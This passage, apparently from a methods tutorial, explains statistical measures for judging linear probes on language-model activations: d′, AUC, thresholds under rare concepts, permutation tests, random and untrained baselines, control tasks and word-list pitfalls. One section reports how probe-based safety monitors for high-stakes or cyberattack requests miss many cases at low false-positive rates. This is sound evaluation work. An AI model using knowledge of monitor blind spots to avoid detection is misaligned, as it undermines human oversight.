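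Both figures apply to one threshold, while a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve covers every threshold. It plots the detection rate (the share of positives above the threshold) against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from above the highest score to below the lowest. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counting half. A score unrelated to the concept has an AUC of 0.5.

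In the four-word example, both female words score higher than both male words, so the AUC is 1. All four words also score above 0, so a threshold of 0 gives an accuracy of only 50%. AUC is therefore a good measure of whether a direction puts examples in the right order, but it doesn't measure how well a particular threshold classifies them.

### What the measures are worth in the normal case

If the scores in both classes are normal with the same spread, d′ determines all the other figures. Shift and rescale the scores so that the negatives have mean 0, the positives have mean d′ and both have standard deviation 1. With equally many examples in each class, the best threshold is where the two bell curves cross, at d′/2, because above that point a score is more likely to come from a positive. Let Φ(x) be the share of a standard normal distribution below x. A negative falls below the threshold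 with probability Φ(d′/2), and by symmetry a positive falls above it with the same probability. So

best accuracy = Φ(d′/2).

For AUC, draw one positive and one negative and subtract the negative's score from the positive's. The difference is normal with mean d′ and variance 1 + 1 = 2. The positive wins if the difference is above zero, so

AUC = Φ(d′/√2).

| d′ | Best accuracy | AUC | Overlap of the two curves | Detected at 1% false positives |
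|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 0.76 | 62% | 9% |
| 2 | 84% | 0.92 | 32% | 37% |
| 3 | 93% | 0.98 | 13% | 75% |

The same separation looks different depending on which column you read. An AUC of 0.92 corresponds to 84% accuracy and to curves that share a third of their area, so the separation is further from perfect than the AUC alone suggests.

*Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (Das and Geisler, 2020) extends d′ to classes of any shape by inverting the accuracy formula. The resulting index is the d′ that two normal classes of equal spread would need to reach the same best accuracy. A more common approach with unequal spreads is to divide the difference in means by the root mean square of the two standard deviations. For normal scores, the AUC formula still holds exactly with this version, but the accuracy formula does not. Das and Geisler found that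 the root-mean-square version can understate the best possible discrimination by nearly 30%. It is zero when the two means coincide, but two thresholds, one on each side of the mean, can then separate the classes better than one, because an example far from the mean in either direction is more likely to belong to the wider class.

Outliers are a more common problem. If two classes have d′ = 3 and we add 100 to the score of one positive in every hundred, the positives' standard deviation rises from 1 to about 10, and d′ falls to about 0.6. AUC stays at 0.98 because it depends only on the order of the scores. An easy check is to compute AUC both from the formula and directly from the scores, as *Automated Perceptually-Motivated Assessment of Photographic Consistency in Paired Clinical Photographs* (2026) does for a measure of how well two medical photographs match. If the two values disagree,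 the normal model is a poor fit.

### A threshold in the wrong place

Suppose d′ is 2 and the threshold is one standard deviation too high, so that it sits at the positive mean. The test now classifies 98% of negatives correctly but only 50% of positives, and its accuracy drops from 84% to 74%. A threshold one standard deviation too low gives the same accuracy with the errors reversed. In general, a threshold that is off by e standard deviations has an accuracy of

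½[Φ(d′/2 + e) + Φ(d′/2 − e)].

Small errors in the threshold barely reduce accuracy. It is still 83% at e = 0.25, but falls to 58% at e = 2. AUC stays at 0.92 because moving the threshold doesn't change any score. Accuracy also falls while AUC stays the same if the threshold is fixed and a new kind of text raises or lowers every score by the same amount.

When accuracy is low, it helps to check the AUC before concluding that the direction has failed. If the AUC is high, the examples are mostly in the right order, and a better threshold may be enough to raise accuracy. A high AUC on new material doesn't mean that the old threshold still works there.

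### When the concept is rare

Researchers usually test on equal numbers of positives and negatives, but most concepts worth detecting are rare in ordinary text. If d′ = 3, the midpoint threshold is 93% accurate on both classes. In a set of 10,000 texts where 100 contain the concept, the test detects 93 of the 100 but also flags 6.7% of the other 9,900, which is 661 false alarms. About 12% of its positive results are therefore correct (93 of 754), even though the direction, threshold, balanced accuracy and AUC are all the same as in a balanced test.

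A higher threshold helps. Das and Geisler's optimal rule for normal classes takes both frequency and cost into account. For a single score with standard deviation s in each class, it reduces to

t = (m₊ + m₋)/2 + (s/d′) · ln(p₋c₋ / p₊c₊),

where p₋ and p₊ are the shares of negative and positive texts, c₋ is the cost of a false alarm and c₊ the cost of a miss. With 99 negatives for every positive, equal costs and d′ = 3, the threshold moves up by ln(99)/3, or about 1.5 standard deviations. The test then flags about 61 of the 10,000 texts, and 49 of them contain the concept. That is 80% instead of 12%, but the test now misses half of the texts it was meant to find. Its accuracy is 99.4%, against 99% for always answering "no".

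In the formula, weighting false alarms ten times as heavily as misses moves the threshold exactly as far as making negatives ten times as common. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which describes probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, gives false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks 5 and false alarms on harmless security questions 2. Attacks are very rare, so even a low false-positive rate would affect many ordinary users.

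### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

AUC averages over the whole ROC curve, but for a rare concept only the part with a low false-positive rate matters in practice. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm. Their best probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, had an average AUC above 0.95 on the development data. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it detected 43% of the high-stakes cases.

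The two figures are less contradictory than they look. In the normal model, an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to d′ = 2.33 and to a detection rate of 50% at 1% false positives. Half of each test set was high-stakes, which also makes the probe look better than it would in use. If 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, only about 30% of its alarms would be right. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that it can't serve as the only monitor where false alarms affect users directly. They suggest using it as a low-compute filter that passes suspicious cases to a model that needs more compute.

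The normal model sometimes greatly overestimates the detection rate. Suppose d′ is 3, but 2% of the negatives score above every positive. The AUC falls only from 0.98 to 0.96, but the detection rate at 1% false positives falls from 75% to zero, because the threshold must be high enough to exclude at least half of those negatives, which puts it above every positive.

A monitor with a high AUC can still miss many positives when its threshold is fixed in advance, as in Gao's tests. On high-stakes inputs, a monitor that used only activations had an AUC of 0.945. Gao allowed a false-positive rate of 5% and chose the threshold from 69 separate negatives. With so few, only the highest of their scores met his standard of certainty. At that threshold, the monitor detected 50% of the positives and had an actual false-positive rate of 1%. Part of the loss therefore came from the caution that a small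 sample requires, and more negatives might have allowed a lower threshold. In another setting, a monitor had an AUC of 0.922 over single attempts at a task, but with the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, it detected none of the 38 cases that included an unsafe attempt.

Gao also found that AUC can fall while useful detection improves. In a monitor that predicts whether a model will refuse a request, training for low false-positive rates reduced the AUC from 0.934 to 0.918. At the threshold for 10% false positives, however, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell. A similar attempt at 5% made detection worse, and Gao calls the result exploratory because he had already seen the test data.

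A false-positive rate also has to be defined for a particular unit, such as a token, a message or a conversation. If a monitor checks an agent's task at ten points, each with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of harmless tasks will trigger at least one. A threshold chosen for single tokens or messages is therefore too low to keep the same false-positive rate over whole conversations.

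### Effect sizes, histograms and neutral examples

Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros (2026), in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models*, show why an effect size should be reported alongside the usual score. For each of four models, they used social media posts about self-harm to measure the AUC of a logistic regression probe and, separately, Cohen's d along the difference-in-means direction. Cohen's d is the difference in mean scores divided by the root mean square of the two standard deviations, the version of d′ for unequal spreads. The raw differences in mean scores would have been useless for comparison because they ranged from 3.1 to 6,767 depending on the model and data set. The last column below gives Φ(d/√2) for their results on the cleaner of two data sets, which has 600 posts.

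| Model | AUC of the probe | Cohen's d | AUC implied by d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.923 | 2.03 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 0.952 | 2.06 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 0.972 | 2.08 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.969 | 1.18 | 0.80 |

Gemma's probe is nearly as good as the best one, but its difference in means separates the posts far less well. A logistic regression probe also projects onto one direction, so Gemma does have a direction other than the difference in means that orders the posts well. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros conclude that the most accurate probes are not always the most linearly separable, but they misleadingly describe Gemma's signal as spread over many dimensions instead of concentrated in one direction. The difference in means probably separates the posts less well because scores along it vary widely within each class, a problem that linear discriminant analysis corrects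 and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also describes. A few extreme scores could have the same effect on d, and the AUC of the projected scores would help distinguish these two explanations.

The d values may also be somewhat inflated. The AUCs come from cross-validation, in which each post is scored by a probe fitted without it, but the paper doesn't describe a similar split for d.

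Histograms of the two classes show how the scores are distributed, which no single figure can. An accuracy of 84% might come from two bell curves with d′ = 2, or from a test that detects 68% of the positives by a wide margin and scores the other 32% exactly like negatives. In the second case, the direction probably encodes a narrower concept than the label, and changing the threshold won't fix the errors. Espinosa-Anke and Perez-Almendros plotted these histograms for their harder data set and found two humps with overlapping tails. They also read the probe's errors and found that the posts it missed were mostly figurative or about news, legal cases or pop culture, while many of its false alarms were posts promoting mental health awareness.

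Neutral examples belong in the same plot, because a test with two classes assigns every input to one of them, even an input that fits neither. Suppose praise scores around 2 along a direction and complaints score around 0. If plain factual sentences score around 1, the direction plausibly runs from negative to positive sentiment. If they score around 2, the direction separates complaints from everything else. Accuracy on praise and complaints is the same in both cases.

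Test sets often leave out this middle ground on purpose. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, and discarded conversations rated 4 to 7 so that the labels would be unambiguous. This is reasonable for training, but it means their detection rates apply only to clear cases. A monitor in use would also have to score the conversations in between, and some of them would fall on each side of any threshold.

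## How much separation chance alone produces

An accuracy is informative only when compared with a baseline, the accuracy that the same procedure reaches when the labels are unrelated to the activations. For two classes of equal size, this baseline is 50% if the researcher fixed the direction, its sign, the threshold and the layer before looking at the test labels. Each choice made using those labels raises the baseline, which can reach 100% when there are only a few words.

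### Fitting a direction to coin tosses

Suppose a researcher labels each example by tossing a coin and then looks for a direction and a threshold that separate heads from tails. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often this succeeds. Mehlig (2019), in *Artifical Neural Networks*, gives the share of all labellings of p points that a classifier with q adjustable numbers can separate:

share = (½)^(p−1) · [C(p−1, 0) + C(p−1, 1) + … + C(p−1, q−1)],

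where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. If p is no larger than q, the share is 1. Mehlig fixes the threshold at zero, so q is the number of coordinates. A free threshold is one more adjustable number, which is why *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) uses the number of coordinates plus one.

The proof in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) adds the points one at a time. If a boundary that separates a given labelling of the first p points can pass exactly through the new point, tilting it slightly puts that point on either side, so both labels are possible. Otherwise only one is. Forcing the boundary through the new point leaves q − 1 adjustable numbers, so the number of labellings that allow both labels equals the number of labellings of p points that can be separated with q − 1 adjustable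 numbers. Adding this to the number that can be separated with q gives the total for p + 1 points, and repeating the step gives the formula.

With two coordinates and a threshold, q is 3. Four points have 16 possible labellings, and the formula gives ⅛ × (1 + 3 + 3) = ⅞, so 14 of them are separable. If the points are the corners of a square, the other two labellings are those that put one pair of opposite corners in one class and the other pair in the other class.

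For a model with 4,096 coordinates, q is 4,097. A direction and a threshold can separate any labelling of up to 4,097 examples, because each example adds one equation in 4,097 unknowns. At 8,194 examples, they can still separate half of all labellings. By the formula, the separable share falls sharply around that point, from 98.5% at 8,000 examples to about 1% at 8,400.

Perfect accuracy on the fitting data therefore shows nothing about the concept unless there are thousands of examples. Most studies have far fewer. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, for example, has 144 texts per concept.

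The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on up to the number of coordinates. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) calls this a rather weak condition, and adds that if the points lie in a smaller subspace, the count applies with that subspace's dimension. If all activations lay exactly in a 50-dimensional subspace, the guarantee would hold for at most 51 examples. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that points in special positions allow fewer separable labellings. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) states the theorem's count as an upper limit for any set of points.

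In an extreme case that occurs in language models, all the points coincide and no labelling separates them. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, read activations at the full stop that ended every sentence. Before the first layer, the activation at a full stop is the same whatever came before it.

The difference in means can also separate classes by chance, although it has no weights to tune. Each example is included in its own class's average, which pulls its score towards the correct side. If the activations are pure noise with equal variance in each of k dimensions, and there are n examples per class, d′ on the fitting data is about √(2k/n). With 4,096 dimensions and 100 examples per class, d′ is 9, which is practically perfect separation. With 50 dimensions and five examples per class, it is 4.5, or 99% accuracy.

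### A random direction with a tuned threshold

A researcher might take a direction from elsewhere, such as a different data set, and use the words being tested only to choose its sign and threshold. With few words, these two choices are enough to produce high accuracy even from a direction unrelated to the concept.

For a threshold t, let F₊(t) be the share of positive words that score at or below t, and F₋(t) the same share for negative words. The test gets 1 − F₊(t) of the positives and F₋(t) of the negatives right, so with equal classes its accuracy is

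½ + ½[F₋(t) − F₊(t)].

If the researcher may also flip the direction, the sign of the bracket doesn't matter. The best accuracy is then ½ + D/2, where D is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between the two shares at any threshold.

We can find the distribution of D under chance by counting the possible orders of the labels. If we sort the words by score and keep a running count, adding one for each positive word and subtracting one for each negative word, D is the count's greatest distance from zero divided by n, the number of words in each class. If the scores are unrelated to the labels and there are no ties, every order of positive and negative words is equally likely. With five words in each class, there are C(10, 5) = 252 orders.

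We can count the walks that reach height m by reflecting the part of each walk after it first gets there. The reflected walk ends at 2m, and C(2n, n − m) walks end there. Doubling this number includes the walks that reach −m, but counts those that reach both heights twice, so we subtract them once. For n = 5, 2 orders reach a distance of 5, 20 reach at least 4, 90 at least 3, 220 at least 2, and all 252 at least 1. The average distance is (2 + 20 + 90 + 220 + 252)/252 = 2.32, and the average accuracy is 0.5 + 2.32/10 = 73%. For ten plus ten words, the same count covers 184,756 orders.

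| Accuracy of a random direction at its best threshold | 5 + 5 words | 10 + 10 words |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 73% | 67% |
| Chance of 80% or more | 35.7% | 5.2% |
| Chance of 90% or more | 7.9% | 0.2% |
| Chance of 100% | 0.8% | 0.001% |

An accuracy of 80% with five words per class is only a little better than a random direction achieves on average. With two words per class, as in the example of queen, duchess, duke and king, a random direction separates the classes perfectly one time in three. The amount by which a random direction's average accuracy exceeds 50% shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of words per class. With 100 words per class, the average is still about 56%.

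### Choosing the best of many layers

Testing every layer of a 32-layer model gives 32 chances to find separation by luck. If the layers were independent, the chance that at least one of them perfectly separated two groups of five words along a random direction would be 1 − (1 − 2/252)³², or 22.5%. The chance that at least one classified 90% or more of the words correctly would be 93%. With two groups of ten words, the chance that at least one layer reached 80% or more would be 82%.

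Neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so the true figures are lower. If the 32 layers behaved like five independent ones, the chance of perfectly separating five words from five others would be 4%. A researcher can't work out the effective number of independent layers from the architecture alone, because it also depends on the words, and so has to measure the effect of the search on the data at hand.

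*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known case of the same error. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found spots in its brain that appeared to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. The paper repeats the error on purpose with BERT, a language model from 2018, whose weights were all replaced with random numbers. Several of the main axes of variation at each layer correlated with the sentiment of 300 film reviews at the usual 5% significance level.

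### What ten correct held-out examples establish

Held-out examples remove all of this inflation but leave the uncertainty of a small sample. If a test classifies ten of ten held-out words correctly, luck alone is a poor explanation, because coin flips would do that only once in 1,024 attempts. But a test with a true accuracy of 69% would also do it 2.5% of the time, since 0.69¹⁰ is about 0.025. The 95% interval for the true accuracy therefore runs from 69% to 100%.

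With n successes and no errors, the lower end of this interval is 0.025^(1/n). It reaches 90% after 36 successes in a row and 95% after 72. The calculation assumes the words are independent random draws from all the words the claim is about. A hand-picked list is not such a sample, and the interval doesn't account for that difference.

### Shuffling the labels and repeating everything

The formulas above cover simple procedures. For a real one, with cross-validation, a penalty to choose and a search over layers, the standard remedy is a permutation test, which measures what the procedure scores on meaningless labels:

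1. Shuffle the labels among the examples, keeping the class sizes the same.
2. Repeat every step that used the labels, including the choice of sign, layer, token position, penalty and threshold.
3. Record the figure that the paper would have reported, such as the accuracy at the best layer.
4. Do this B times and compute p = (1 + the number of shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels)/(B + 1).

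The added 1 counts the real labelling as one of the possible labellings, so p can never be zero. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that the smallest possible p is 0.048 with 20 shuffles and 0.0099 with 100.

Vicidomini ran the test this way on 45 pairs of true and false statements. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best of 29 layers separated true from false with a held-out AUC of 0.938. Vicidomini then swapped "true" and "false" at random within the pairs and repeated the scan over layers 200 times. With these random labels, the best layer's AUC averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of the runs. The original AUC of 0.938 is far above both figures, but the right baseline for it is 0.588 rather than the usual chance level of 0.5.

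The difference between the average layer and the best layer under shuffled labels matters more when the real results are weaker. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, probes for whether a medical answer is correct had AUCs between 0.71 and 0.77. With shuffled labels, the AUC averaged 0.488 over all layers, which the paper describes as near chance, but the best layer reached 0.622 in one of the 16 combinations of model and writing style. The real AUCs still exceed 0.622, though by a smaller margin than a comparison with 0.488 suggests.

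*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) is a careful example that uses 100 prompts about conflicting values. Its probe uses the activation just before the model starts to answer to predict whether judges will label the answer as derailed. An inner round of cross-validation chooses the penalty, an outer round measures the accuracy, and the whole procedure runs again on 200 shuffles of the labels at each layer. This accounts for every choice made within a layer. A researcher who then reports the best layer should also compare its accuracy with that of the best layer in each shuffle.

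A test can be too lenient if it leaves out a step of the analysis. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) simulated a search for benchmark questions that a model had seen in training. When there was nothing to find, a method that resampled the questions but kept the fitted probe raised a false alarm in up to 9% of runs, compared with 2% for a permutation test that refitted the probe. Braun's own procedure also subtracted an estimated baseline, which the shuffles treated as fixed. For one result on a real model, p rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 once Braun allowed for the variation in that estimate.

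The shuffles should also respect the structure of the data. If each word appears in three sentences, all three should get the same shuffled label, because otherwise the meaningless labels are harder to predict than the real ones for reasons unrelated to the concept. For counterfactual pairs, the shuffle should swap labels within each pair, which limits what a small test can show. Five pairs allow 32 patterns of swaps. If the procedure chooses its own sign, swapping all five pairs gives the same score as swapping none, so at least two of the 32 patterns match the real result. The p-value therefore can't fall below 6.25%, and even the cleanest result misses the usual 5% level. With six pairs, the minimum is 3.1%.

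A small p-value shows that the labels and the activations are related. Li and Kim required this before calling a grammaticality probe successful, among other conditions. Its accuracy over repeated fits had to be significantly higher than that of probes fitted to shuffled labels. This is a sensible minimum, but the relation could still come from sentence length or some other surface cue, because shuffling the labels breaks their link with the cue as well as with the concept. Lee and colleagues, who list only two papers that test the linear representation hypothesis statistically, object that such a test can reject a particular description of activations without linear structure but can't confirm that the structure is linear.

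### Random directions

A different check keeps the real labels and tests whether the fitted direction separates the classes better than a few hundred random directions, each with its own tuned threshold. Each random direction is a vector of independent standard normal numbers divided by its Euclidean norm.

In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of about 1/64 with any given direction. If activations varied equally in all dimensions, a concept with a d′ of 3 along its best direction would have a d′ of only about 0.05 along a random one, and random directions would score close to the chance figures in the table above. But real activations vary far more along some axes than others. If one axis accounts for 90% of the variance within each class, and the classes differ along it with a d′ of 2, scores along almost any random direction mostly reflect that axis,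 and a typical random direction has a d′ of about 1.8.

If random directions separate the classes nearly as well as the fitted one, the labels may be easy to predict, but the accuracy is no reason to single out the fitted direction. A permutation test would not reveal this, because accuracy on shuffled labels would be low and the real result would look highly significant.

### Untrained models

Another baseline keeps the texts, labels and procedure but replaces the model's trained weights with random ones. This baseline can be high, as with Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network, because a random layer transforms its input but keeps most of the information in it. If the words of a text reveal the label, a probe can often still recover the label after several random layers.

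*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* compares trained models with 100 randomised copies each. Probes for the sentiment of 1,000 film reviews beat random guessing by a wide margin on every layer of BERT. However, no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised models, although the gap widened in the later layers. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable. These models are small and old, so the results can't be assumed to hold for current ones without a new test.

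A third experiment in the same paper kept the trained word vectors and randomised only the layers above them. Linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations at the place names. Probes on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location. Probes on the output of the random layers explained about 38%, and probes on the output of the trained layers explained slightly more than those on the word vectors. Most of the location information that a probe finds in this model is therefore already in the word vectors for the place names, and the trained layers add a little.

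A probe's accuracy on an untrained model shows how much accuracy it could obtain from the input without any learned processing. High accuracy there doesn't show that the trained model lacks the concept, but a claim about what the trained model computes should rest on how far the probe's accuracy on that model exceeds this baseline.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from recognising individual words and memorising their labels. Their main task was to predict which of 45 parts of speech each word in newspaper text belonged to, using the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random category and kept it the same in every sentence, so "run" had the same category as a noun and as a verb. A probe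 can succeed at the control task only by identifying each word and memorising its category during fitting.

Selectivity is a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task, which uses random categories. A linear probe reached 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random categories, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network did nearly as well on labels with no linguistic content. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered its accuracy on parts of speech by 0.1 points.

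Selectivity also changed the comparison with an untrained network. These are the linear probe's results, with the accuracy on random categories worked out from the other two columns:

| Activations | Parts of speech | Random categories | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random layers on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

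A probe on ELMo's second layer identifies parts of speech barely more accurately than one on random layers. But individual words are harder to identify from the second layer, so a probe there has less opportunity to memorise. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe's accuracy must depend more on properties that the model has learned.

Their linear probe had 45 outputs, each with its own weights. For a single direction and a yes/no concept, the control task gives each word a random yes or no. If the activations of each word form a tight cluster, Cover's count applies roughly to words instead of examples, and one direction in 4,096 dimensions can fit random labels for several thousand words. Control accuracy may then be close to 100% on words from the fitting set, but it averages 50% on new words because their labels are random. A control task is therefore most useful when the same words occur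 in the fitting and test sets.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the idea to features other than words. It uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning help the model recover the right answer when copied into a run without reasoning. Activations from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives every position its own random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the effect of position and removes everything else. All 50 probes had a higher AUC than the second control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

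High selectivity does not by itself show that the activations genuinely encode the property, because a probe that relies on a surface cue shared by many words would also do well on the real task and badly on the random one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, still presents selectivity as the standard baseline, and overstates what a high value shows by treating it as a sign of genuine encoding.

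### Objections, and two measures based on information

Accuracy on the control task depends on the model as well as the probe, so random labels don't test the probe alone. The differences between ELMo's layers suggest this, as do the results in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which introduces a probe that works by prompting the model. That probe scored 74.48% on random categories, about 20 points below its score on real parts of speech. This gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other experiments pointed to the opposite. The paper suggests that activations encode which word is present, and that this information helps with any task defined word by word.

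In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue that there is no reason to prefer probes that are bad at memorising words, because memorising words is part of knowing a language. They propose measuring the information that activations carry about a label, meaning how much knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. Any probe overestimates the remaining uncertainty on average, and the most accurate probe overestimates it least, so they recommend using the most accurate probe available, however complex.

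The baseline is a set of word vectors that ignore context. For English parts of speech, the initial uncertainty is 3.61 bits. BERT's activations reduce it to 0.23 bits and the context-free vectors reduce it to 0.39, so context adds 0.16 bits of information, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. BERT did better than the baseline in only five of eleven languages. In the others, the estimated gain was zero or negative. The true gain cannot be negative, so the negative estimates reflect the difficulty of training the probes on limited data.

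Their argument has an awkward consequence, which they accept. If no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about any label as the sentence itself, so a perfect probe reveals nothing about the model. The remaining question is how easily the information can be extracted, and they leave it to others to define ease of extraction. This is less of a problem for the threshold test, because restricting the probe to one direction is part of the claim that one direction is enough and needs no separate defence. The objection to selectivity still holds, because low selectivity means only that the probe could have memorised the labels, which doesn't refute the claim.

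Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily a probe can extract labels from activations. Their measure is the number of bits that a sender who knows the labels needs to transmit them all to a receiver who has only the activations. In one version, the sender transmits a small first batch without a model, using one bit per yes/no label. Both sides then fit the same probe to that batch, use its probabilities to encode the next batch, and refit after each one. A label to which the probe gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a confident correct prediction adds almost nothing to the total, while a confident mistake adds many bits. If the pattern is simple, the probe learns it from the early batches and the total stays low.

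On ELMo's context-free word vectors, their neural-network probe was more accurate on the random categories (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but encoding the random categories took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. Across ten probe settings at this layer, accuracy was higher for the random categories in eight, while code length was shorter for the real ones in all ten. Code length also separated trained from untrained models more clearly than accuracy did. For parts of speech in a larger data set, accuracy was 97.8% with ELMo's first layer and 95.7% with its randomised counterpart, while encoding the labels took 192,000 bits with the trained layer and 294,000 with the randomised one.

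The same accounting shows that a handful of words provides little evidence. Sending ten yes/no labels without a model takes ten bits. A direction that separates the ten words perfectly can save at most those ten bits, and the sender still has to convey which of the many possible directions to use.

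## What tests on single words can and cannot show

Word lists are quick to make and run, but they can produce a high accuracy for several reasons that have little to do with the concept. A researcher can write down twenty positive and twenty negative adjectives in a few minutes, the labels seem obvious, and each word takes one short run of the model. Single words also lack some of the surface cues of longer texts, such as topic and layout. For a concept that belongs to word meaning, such as whether a noun refers to a woman, a list seems to be the most direct test.

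### How a word list can mislead

People who write lists of test words think of clear cases first, so their lists can overstate how well a direction works across the whole vocabulary. Suppose a direction's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the sentiment people see in words, and both are normally distributed around zero. The sign of the score then matches the sign of the sentiment for 70% of all words, but for 93% of words two standard deviations from neutral, as "horrible" and "superb" might be.

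Word lists also tend to contain near-synonyms. The adjectives that Tigges and colleagues used to fit their sentiment directions include "pleasant", "dreadful" and "amazing", and their test adjectives include "pleasing", "appalling" and "phenomenal". Models usually give near-synonyms similar activations, so a direction that fits "pleasant" will probably get "pleasing" right even if it captures nothing that all positive words share. Twenty test words from five families of synonyms are closer to five independent examples than to twenty. Counting them as five lowers the bottom of the 95% interval after a perfect score from 83% to 48%.

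The two lists may differ in frequency or part of speech as well as in the concept. If the positive words are on average 1.5 standard deviations more frequent than the negative ones, a threshold on frequency alone classifies 77% of the words correctly. Part of speech can even help predict spelling. *What do tokens know about their characters and how do they know it* (Kaushal and Mahowald, 2022) reports that about 12% of American English words contain the letter "y", but 85% of adverbs do. A probe for the letter could therefore do fairly well by recognising adverbs.

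Many words have no single vector to test because the model splits them into several tokens. LLaMA-2 splits "princess" into "prin" and "cess", so Park and colleagues, who needed one vector per word, had to leave it out. In *Frame Representation Hypothesis*, Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) found that, for most models, less than 1% of the entries in a multilingual dictionary were single tokens. The share is much higher among common English words, so the words left to test are the frequent ones. The same tokens can also form unrelated words. In Gemma 2, "ad" followed by "mit" makes the English "admit", and "mit" followed by "ad" makes the Spanish "mitad" (half). Using the activation at a word's last token helps, because from the first layer on it can reflect the earlier tokens, whereas a fixed vector for "cess" is the same in every word.

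A word with several senses makes the label uncertain. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, note that "king" and "queen" differ in gender, first letter, and rank in a pack of cards. A single pair can't show which of these differences its direction represents. They add that some concepts have no suitable word pair. Falsehood, for example, belongs to the whole sentence "The earth is flat" rather than to any one word in it.

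Testing only positive and negative words doesn't show how the threshold classifies neutral ones. "Table" also gets a score on the "Love" minus "Hate" direction, so the threshold labels it positive or negative. Using only two classes may also force researchers to label words whose sentiment is unclear. Tigges and colleagues, for example, count "modern" and "crisp" as positive test adjectives, and "ancient" and "flat" as negative.

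### Word analogies

Researchers ran into many of these problems a decade ago with systems such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one fixed vector whatever sentence it appears in. In the analogy tests that Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013, the system answers "man is to king as woman is to what?" by computing king − man + woman and returning the word with the nearest vector. High scores on these tests popularized the idea that a relation such as male/female corresponds to one direction.

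In the early collection, on which GloVe scored 75%, more than half of the questions about meaning (5,030 of 8,869) were about capital cities. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) built a broader set, BATS, with 50 word pairs for each of 40 relations, divided equally among inflection, word formation, dictionary relations such as synonymy, and facts about the world. GloVe scored under 30% on it. The vectors had the same kind of structure in both cases, but the early collection happened to contain a larger share of the relations for which the arithmetic works.

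The scoring rule also inflated the results. Systems usually exclude the three words in the question from the possible answers, because otherwise the nearest word is often one of them. In a made-up example, the vectors are king (6, 1), queen (6, 3), man (1, 1) and woman (1.8, 1). The difference between woman and man is (0.8, 0), which is at right angles to the difference between queen and king, (0, 2), so the two pairs share no direction. King − man + woman is (6.8, 1), and the nearest word is "king". With "king" excluded, the nearest word is "queen", so the system is marked correct only because queen is close to king.

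The same rule distorted claims about bias. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2020) pointed out in *Fair Is Better than Sensational* that a system asked "man is to doctor as woman is to what?" cannot answer "doctor" if the rule excludes words in the question. It has to give another word, which a reader may then take as evidence of prejudice in the vectors.

### How the choice of seed words changes the result

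Researchers studying social bias also directly measure how close words lie to two short lists of seed words, such as male and female terms. The result can depend heavily on the seeds, even when each choice looks like a reasonable way to define gender. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2019), in *Understanding Undesirable Word Embedding Associations*, compared "door" and "curtain". They found that "door" was the more male of the two when the seeds were "masculine" and "feminine", but the more female when the seeds were "boyish" and "girlish".

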